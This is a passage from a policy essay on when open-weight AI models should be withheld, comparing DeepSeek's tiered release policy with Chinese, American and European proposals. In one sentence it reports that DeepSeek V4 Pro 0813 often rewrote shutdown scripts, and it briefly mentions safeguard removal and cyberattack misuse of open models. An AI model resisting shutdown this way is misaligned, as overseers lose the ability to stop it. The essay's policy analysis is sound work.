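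The results of the manipulation tests affect whether DeepSeek can release the model at all, because the weights are a single set and it can't publish only the part that knows biology. Suppose the red line is a model that can plan and run a campaign to change a national election with little human help. Testers find that this model is very persuasive in long conversations but loses track of a campaign after a few days. If the committee thinks that keeps the model far enough below the red line, DeepSeek can document its reasoning and publish the weights.

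If the committee isn't convinced, DeepSeek could keep the model on its servers, provided the hosted version passes its own assessment. DeepSeek could also retrain the model to be less manipulative. A new score of 56 would bring it down to L2, but DeepSeek would have to repeat the other tests in case the retraining had changed something else.

DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 illustrates a possible gap in the ratings. Concordia AI found that its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight models in every area tested. It would therefore probably have been rated L1 in every area, even though it often rewrote shutdown scripts. Guancha and Liu describe the levels as comparisons of ability, so under their description this behavior wouldn't affect the rating. Cheng describes L1 as a comparison of risk, which could include it. The normal evaluation might still catch the problem, but at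 L1 DeepSeek would not have to do a red-line analysis or consult its committee.

### Whether the standard can drift

The strongest open-weight model sets the upper limit of L1, so the limit rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger one. An L1 release can't raise it, because the released model is weaker than one people can already download. To raise the limit even slightly, DeepSeek would have to release a model at L2 or L3, and both levels require a red-line analysis.

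Suppose the red line for cyberattacks is a score of 80, DeepSeek insists on a margin of 10 points, and the best open-weight model scores 50. DeepSeek publishes models that score 55, 60, 65 and 70. Each adds only five points to what attackers could already get. The next model scores 75. It also adds only five points, but it is only five points below the red line, so DeepSeek has to withhold it. A rule based only on marginal risk would have let DeepSeek continue the series indefinitely.

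The red line gives no such protection against other companies. If a competitor with looser rules publishes a model that scores 85 and DeepSeek's next model scores 84, DeepSeek's model is L1. DeepSeek can then publish it without a red-line analysis, even though both models are past the line.

DeepSeek could argue, mostly correctly, that withholding its own model would achieve little because attackers would use the better one. But a slightly weaker model can still add danger if it is much cheaper or easier to run, which comparing scores alone would not show. At the prices AISI used for its simulated network attack, a criminal with a fixed budget could make almost forty attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for every one with GLM-5.2.

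DeepSeek could close much of the gap by doing a red-line analysis whenever the strongest open-weight model might itself cross a red line. It might well conclude that one more release makes little difference, but it would at least have considered the question.

The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves, with weaker justification. A better open-weight model gives attackers a better alternative, so releasing a slightly less capable model adds less danger. Most attackers can't freely use a better closed model, yet its release can still move DeepSeek's candidate from L3 to L2, where DeepSeek no longer needs to document a safety margin.

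Another reason to be more careful at the closed frontier is that nobody has much experience with models that capable. With a less capable model, a danger that testers overlooked may already have shown up in a closed model released several months earlier, where the provider could respond to it. Some Chinese experts rely on this when they say that American companies will probably encounter new dangers first. It is a reasonable argument for treating L3 models with special caution, but it doesn't make an L2 release harmless.

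DeepSeek also plans to record the severity and likelihood of each danger it identifies, the uncertainty and its source, and the release's marginal contribution alongside the cumulative one. The cumulative figure is supposed to show what a series of small increases adds up to, so the record could reveal drift.

How well this works depends on the baseline. If DeepSeek measured every release against the open-weight models of December 2026, the committee could see the total grow as releases accumulated. If it updated the baseline after each release, the total would keep returning to almost nothing. DeepSeek would also have to count its competitors' models, because attackers can use those too. Cheng's account mentions no cumulative total at which DeepSeek must stop, so the committee could use the record as described to notice drift, but only the red lines could prevent it.

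### Who decides that the margin is wide enough

The red lines are much less exact than a score of 80. DeepSeek takes them from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Guancha, there are five red lines across the four areas, and for each one evaluators consider where the model will operate, who might cause harm, and what the model would enable them to do.

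If a model can break into a poorly defended company network, few criminals may be able to use it for long on a server whose operator checks customers' identities. But if DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, evaluators have to consider everyone who might use it, from teenagers to intelligence services, and every network they might attack. Evaluators must also guess how much better other people will become at fine-tuning the model over the next few years. Two careful experts could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the safety margin.

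DeepSeek leaves this judgment to its AI Technology Ethics Committee. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) says the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary.

This is better than leaving the decision to the team that built the model, and lawyers and security staff may notice problems that engineers miss. But every regular member works for a company that wants to release its products, and an outside expert who attends only by invitation has little power to stop a release. Liu doubts that AI companies will reliably enforce their own safety commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

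Commercial interests could also push DeepSeek to withhold a model. Customers would pay most for a model that matches the best closed models, so DeepSeek might keep its weights private for the revenue and cite the policy as the reason. Alibaba has already held back some of its best models, probably for commercial reasons. If DeepSeek withholds an L3 model, that alone would not show that it sacrificed profit for safety.

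DeepSeek says it will publish a model card with every general-purpose model, which would give outsiders some information. The card will confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, summarize the results (including any from outside evaluators), and explain the decision to release. This would be a real improvement, because DeepSeek used to assess its models without publishing the results.

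The model card for an open-weight model is published at the same time as the weights. If a biologist in São Paulo spots a serious mistake in the card's reasoning, other people have already downloaded the model. DeepSeek must document an L3 model's safety margin, but only in its internal records. If it published a summary a month before release, without details useful to attackers, the biologist could object while DeepSeek could still decide to withhold the weights.

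Using another organization's red lines makes it harder for DeepSeek to adjust them to suit a particular model. But Concordia helped write those lines, and DeepSeek paid it to evaluate V4 Pro. Concordia's published findings were unflattering, which counts in its favor. An L3 decision would be more credible if a group with no such ties also reviewed it.

DeepSeek says its licenses and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with them. DeepSeek would have to add restrictions for this promise to have much effect.

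### Releasing in stages or releasing less

DeepSeek must "consider" releasing L2 models in stages. A cautious release might start with a hosted service. DeepSeek could then give the weights to a few hospitals, software companies and testers that can keep them secure, and publish them for everyone several months later. It could respond to problems at every stage before publication.

The early stages of a release reveal some risks better than others. If customers keep trying to use the hosted model for fraud, DeepSeek will learn that fraudsters want it, but it will learn much less about what they could do without filters or what a skilled team could train the model to do. Six months without trouble on a monitored server is therefore only modest evidence that publishing the weights is safe.

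A delay can also lower a model's rating. Suppose a model is L2 for cyberattacks in January and DeepSeek waits until June to publish it. By then a competitor may have published something stronger, which would make DeepSeek's model L1. DeepSeek could then publish it without the committee's approval, even if it had learned nothing from the delay. To prevent this, DeepSeek could keep the stricter rating until the committee had reviewed what happened during each stage.

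A staged release would still help if software companies used the delay to fix the security holes the model found. For biological weapons, it would mainly give testers more time to find out how much the model could help an attacker.

A developer can also publish a weaker version of a model. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce their advanced models' hacking ability because of the risks of publishing weights. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Under DeepSeek's levels, such a reduction could move a model from L3 to L2 without making it weaker than the company's last release.

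Publishing a weakened model is an attractive compromise for a company that wants the publicity of an open release. The full version could go to vetted defenders, who lose some useful help if they have only the published one. But the developer has to protect the full version well, since a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one. DeepSeek says it will guard its models and infrastructure against theft and unauthorized release.

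### Other Chinese proposals

Several Chinese legal scholars would rely less on companies' promises. Chen Bing, for example, proposes three tiers of rules for open-source technology in general. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would register with a regulator. "Strategic and frontier" technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Owners of technology central to national security would in principle keep it closed, though they could share it within a strictly controlled group.

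Chen's plan has a wider purpose than DeepSeek's, and the two could easily lead to different decisions about what to withhold. A method of training well on Huawei chips might be vital to China's security but harmless to the public. Chen could put it in the closed tier, while DeepSeek's four risk areas would give no reason to withhold it. Conversely, a model unusually good at manipulating foreign voters might worry DeepSeek's evaluators more than a Chinese security official.

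Export controls are also hard to apply to published models. People in any country can download a model as soon as it is public, so officials can't allow its release and also choose which countries receive it. For Chen's middle tier, the security assessment would in practice have to determine whether the developer may publish at all.

Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to eventually adopt a similar policy. They think developers would be free to release basic models, while the government would review frontier models for security and restrict the most sensitive ones to domestic use. A Chinese ministry could still have its own copy of the best model, but a Brazilian hospital would lose access to it, so the argument for national independence would apply mainly to China.

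Huang Li's list of banned releases is stricter and simpler. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of chemical or biological weapons, or could be used to find security holes. Unlike DeepSeek's L1, these limits don't change when a competitor publishes something.

Huang's rule is very broad. Any good programming model can find some security holes, and a model with ordinary chemical knowledge could help with some part of a weapon. Taken literally, the rule would ban many models that are already public. A workable version would have to specify how much help is too much, for instance enough to let an untrained person do something that normally takes an expert. Regulators would then have to make the same difficult judgments as DeepSeek's committee, though they wouldn't work for the company that wanted the release.

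These rules differ most in whether anyone has to follow them.

| Rule or proposal | Main test | Strictest outcome | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Comparison with other models, then red lines | No publication without a documented safety margin | Only DeepSeek's own promise |
| Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Red lines based on setting, attackers and abilities | Developers should not let a model cross a red line | No |
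| Chen Bing's three tiers | Importance to the economy and national security | Closed, or shared within a controlled group | No |
| Huang Li's list | Possible help with weapons or security holes | Ban on publishing the weights | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Advice on a wide range of AI risks | Advice to filter hazardous training data | No |
| Export controls of autumn 2026 | Whether controlled technology may leave China | Exporters must obey the restrictions | Yes |

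The AI Safety Governance Framework carries more weight than a scholar's article because it comes from the national standards committee, but it is still only advice. The scholars' Model Law on Artificial Intelligence is even further from being binding, and its full title includes the words "expert draft for suggestions".

The export controls are law, but they don't amount to a tiered system for dangerous models. Judging by Concordia's headline about them, Chinese developers can still publish weights. The controls are also meant to govern which technology leaves China, which only partly overlaps with preventing misuse, since a dangerous model could do harm inside China without being exported.

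Tiered regulation had not become law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. They describe it as a conversation among legal scholars and in Party media that was gaining support. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to ordinary Chinese audiences. That suggests official interest, but it doesn't show where the tiers would start or whether safety would matter more than keeping technology in China.

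A national law could fix the part of the drift problem that DeepSeek can't fix alone. If Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all had to respect the same fixed limits, none of them could exceed those limits and make the next company's release look routine. Foreign developers still could. A Chinese regulator would then face the choice DeepSeek faces now, between holding back a Chinese model that adds little danger and accepting a limit that a foreign developer has moved.

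## How the Western debate differs

Chinese limits on open releases would achieve more if American and European developers accepted similar ones, but Western companies and experts disagree about where the limits should be. On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a large group of technology companies released a letter in favor of open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July. The two sides are closer than they look, because Amodei doesn't want to ban open-weight models and several of the letter's signatories keep their own best models closed.

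### The case for restriction

Western researchers were arguing about open release well before DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI released no language model weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025. In IAPS's early paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a team led by Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote that openness allows outside oversight, speeds up progress and makes control less concentrated. The team also warned that the potential for misuse was growing.

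These considerations have hardly changed since, but withholding a model now gains less time. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By July 2026, the British government's testers estimated the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months.

Amodei describes two "nightmare scenarios" in his post on Anthropic's website. The one he fears most is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds stronger AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the government's models have open weights, since the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army and security ministry can use.

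His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may add to these risks because developers can't easily apply guardrails to the models, monitor their use or withdraw them. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models, since the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good.

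Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He also wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten China too.

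His proposals partly conflict. He expects chip limits to reduce misuse as well, because Chinese laboratories could not train such capable models. But those laboratories publish their weights partly because they are short of chips, so tighter limits might make Chinese models weaker but also give their developers more reason to publish them.

Amodei also doesn't specify which test results should stop a release. DeepSeek's policy leaves much to the company's own committee, but it sets out what the company must do at each level of ability. Without such a rule, a mandatory test might only add a warning to a model that people could download anyway.

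Yoshua Bengio is more worried than Amodei about leaving these decisions to companies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of unknown security holes, to a small group of American technology firms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that Bengio thought open-weight models could eventually be more dangerous than Mythos, because users can strip out their safeguards. But Bengio also objected that Anthropic alone had chosen whom to protect, asking, "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?"

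A Brazilian supporter of open weights might ask the same question. Bengio would answer by proposing a public regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, along with international commitments that include China. These could protect Brazilian banks without giving criminals the model, but no such international system exists yet. Until one does, a country that follows Bengio's advice on open weights depends on the choices of American companies.

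Bengio's exchange with Fu Ying in Paris showed that he doesn't reject open weights altogether. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that his group uses leading open models for safety research and that these models help to share power. The review by Casper and colleagues, which FAR.AI's profile *Yoshua Bengio* lists among his publications, looks forward to "a balance of proprietary and open-weight model development".

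Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organizations guided it. According to IISD, they find that misuse is harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models in particular. They disagree about how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be good enough. The report's press release, which AAP carried, includes a comment that "responsible openness" is essential for India and the Global South. Someone can accept all the report's findings and still want developers to publish most models.

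### Western support for openness

The July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is on Microsoft's website. According to Just Security, 179 AI companies signed it at first, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Despite its title, the signatories include Mistral of France, Siemens of Germany and Sakana AI of Japan.

The signatories make much the same arguments as supporters in China and Brazil. They think open weights let many researchers find flaws and develop safeguards, free customers from dependence on one provider, and keep the gains from AI from being concentrated in a few hands. They also warn that a small number of closed models would become "single points of failure", a phrase DeepSeek's policy echoed in December.

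They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they don't name any capability that would justify withholding a model, which makes them less cautious than DeepSeek and the Chinese lawyers who favor tiered release.

Amodei agrees with the letter's signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He rejects two claims he attributes to them, that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. But the signatories are more careful than this suggests and write only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

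The two sides also focus on different dangers. The signatories' main example is cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find a security hole and fix it. Amodei's is biology. He fears that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that would take years to defend against, even in the best case. Both could be right about their own example, but the developer of a model good at both hacking and biology would have to withhold it if the biological risk were too high, however useful it was to network defenders.

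Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. Axios points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing, since they could do so without publishing their own best models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, has the opposite interest. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi discusses such interests, including those of academics like himself, for whom open models are a "lifeline". He also grants that closed models' safeguards are useful even though they sometimes fail, just as a pistol is better kept in a locked cabinet than on a table.

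Other Western supporters care most about power or competition. Seger, who led the early paper on open release, now works at the Tony Blair Institute and thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalizing open-weight models would favor companies with closed models at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. These are good reasons to want some strong open models, but they don't show that any particular model is safe to publish.

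### A middle position from Brussels

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want developers to publish a model's weights only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be kept under control. Most models could stay open, including many already public. If a more dangerous model had clear scientific value, vetted researchers could download it through a program like the one that gives scientists access to medical data in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox" without receiving the weights.

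AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Without common thresholds, each company decides for itself. In 2025, for example, Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek had meanwhile published an update of R1 that did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure how useful a model is for making weapons, so R1 may still have been less useful for that, but there was no shared test to settle the question.

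The Brussels standard is stricter than DeepSeek's in one important way. It would require DeepSeek to show that its own model was safe enough even if a competitor had already published a more dangerous one. But this could block a release that gave attackers almost nothing new.

Vetted access would also help scientists more than other users. A biologist in São Paulo might qualify, but a ministry that wanted the model for its hospitals probably wouldn't. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They suggest that developers who believe in openness could help people use existing open models instead of publishing ever stronger ones. That might be enough for a rural clinic, but it would be less useful to a government whose network defenders need a model near the frontier.

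The American developer Thinking Machines has proposed something similar. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes safe open-weight models as public goods and accepts that release is irreversible. It recommends thorough testing, staged releases, support for defenders, and research into whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from a model's general intelligence.

### American proposals against Chinese models

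The debate about open weights in Washington is largely about China. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, one expert said that the worry in Washington was about Chinese models, most of which happen to have open weights, and that nobody there was pushing to ban open-weight models as such.

US officials have considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Decoder lists sanctions on Chinese laboratories, security warnings, and an executive order that would make American companies liable if they hosted the models. The Commerce Department drafted rules as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them until K3 revived the idea. Just Security also lists a ban in government systems and an emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions. By mid-November 2026 the administration was considering a milder plan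 to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Two committee chairmen in Congress want to go further. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want an American open-weight initiative, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecom equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

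The chairmen also present evidence of misuse. In September an American developer (Anthropic, judging by Newsroom America's account) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's testers called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The chairmen estimate that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cite public reports that someone broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

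The South Korean case is some of the most serious evidence yet that criminals benefit from open-weight language models, though it doesn't show how much the attacker could have done with other tools. The chairmen's main remedies would do little to prevent this kind of misuse. Rules for American federal contracts wouldn't affect a hacker in another country, and an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful for robbing a bank. The initiative would reduce dependence on China, but to reduce misuse as well, its developers would have to withhold models that were too good at hacking.

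The White House's AI framework also has a gap. It lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review but leaves out open ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials may therefore examine a closed model, which its maker can still correct, while an open model, which nobody can recall, goes without this review. Amodei's proposal to test both kinds would be an improvement.

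These policies also affect how people abroad interpret American warnings. A Brazilian official who sees the US government threaten companies that host Chinese models has more reason to download a copy now and to suspect that talk of danger is protectionism. The official may then dismiss a true warning. Brazilian officials would probably take the same finding about GLM-5.3 more seriously if it came from Concordia AI or a Brazilian laboratory.

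### Where the premises differ

| Position | Main fear | If developers withhold weights | Who should hold the strongest models | What "safety" covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Authoritarian states, then misuse | Misuse is easier to stop, but rivals still build secret models | Developers that test their models, outside authoritarian control | Misuse, alignment and military power |
| Bengio | Misuse and abuse of power | Fewer attackers get the model, but companies choose whom to protect | Companies under public and international oversight | Misuse, control of AI and political power |
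| July letter | A few dominant providers | Customers depend on a few companies | Many organizations | Misuse, hidden failures and overreliance on a few models |
| House chairmen | Dependence on China | American companies need a domestic substitute | American developers | National security |
| Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei | A foreign provider's power to cut off service | Critical systems stay under foreign control | Users with their own copies | National security, including sovereignty |
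| Gomes | Exclusion of countries without computing power | Some people turn to unsupervised tools | Many countries, with international oversight | Misuse, supervision and fair access |

The effect of withholding weights depends on what other developers do. If the comparison with Mythos Preview is right, Anthropic's caution in April delayed the free availability of similar hacking ability by only about four months, because GLM-5.3 came out in August. Software companies could use those months to fix security holes, and the delay might have been longer if Z.ai had accepted the same limit. A supporter of open weights might conclude that American restraint is pointless, but the episode is a better argument for limits that cover both the United States and China than for abandoning limits.

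Choosing a trusted holder is harder. Amodei assumes that a tested American developer can be a responsible custodian of a powerful model. After the June export order, even a hospital in Nairobi that trusts Anthropic completely has reason to doubt this, because the company had to obey the US government. Bengio's regulator might solve that problem, but only if it could also stop the US government from cutting off a foreign hospital.

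Some of the misunderstanding comes from language, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. English has two words, but Western governments don't clearly separate the ideas either. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in a post about open weights, Amodei worries most about another country's military power.

Zhang and Xu argue that open weights improve security, while Bengio warns that they endanger it. Both may be right. The dispute would be easier to settle if each side named the harm it has in mind and the people that harm would affect.

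### How much geography explains

Nationality is a poor guide to views on open weights. Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both run American companies but publicly disagree on the issue. The House chairmen want to limit Chinese models, while the White House adviser David Sacks has championed open weights in general. In China, Huang Li would ban some releases that other lawyers would allow after a security assessment.

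British experts also differ in what they emphasize. AISI writes that publishing a model with strong hacking abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep open weights in case they lose access to American models. A country could act on both concerns by storing a model good enough for its hospitals while opposing the release of one much better at hacking.

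People on opposite sides of the US–China rivalry sometimes describe the same facts. The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who use the phrase "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" for the lasting dependence that cheap technology can create. Zhang Huibin likewise expects Chinese models to bring Chinese rules with them, but welcomes this. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

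Location still affects the risks people face. As an invented example, suppose that publishing a model would add $5 million a year of cybercrime in each of two countries, and that losing foreign closed models would cost each country's hospitals $200 million. A Brazilian official who sees a 5 percent chance of a cutoff each year should value a perfect fallback at $10 million a year and favor the release. An American official who sees a 0.1 percent chance should value it at $200,000 a year and oppose the release. They reason in the same way but reach opposite conclusions because a cutoff is likelier in Brazil. After June 2026, a French official might well agree with the Brazilian.

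Experts in different countries agree most on tiered release. The Centre for Future Generations, Chen Bing and DeepSeek all favor some version of it. Amodei's plan to test only sufficiently capable models also treats weaker ones more leniently. Tse and colleagues, writing mostly from Beijing, draw on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Singapore Consensus and the review by Casper and colleagues, so the agreement probably comes partly from shared research.

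They agree much less about who should run the tests. DeepSeek relies on its own committee, Chen on Chinese officials, Özcan and colleagues on safety institutes, and Bengio on a new regulator. A Chinese or American company is unlikely to let the other country's government veto its releases. A test that might stop a release also has to happen before publication, so the developer would have to give an unreleased model to people its own government may not trust.
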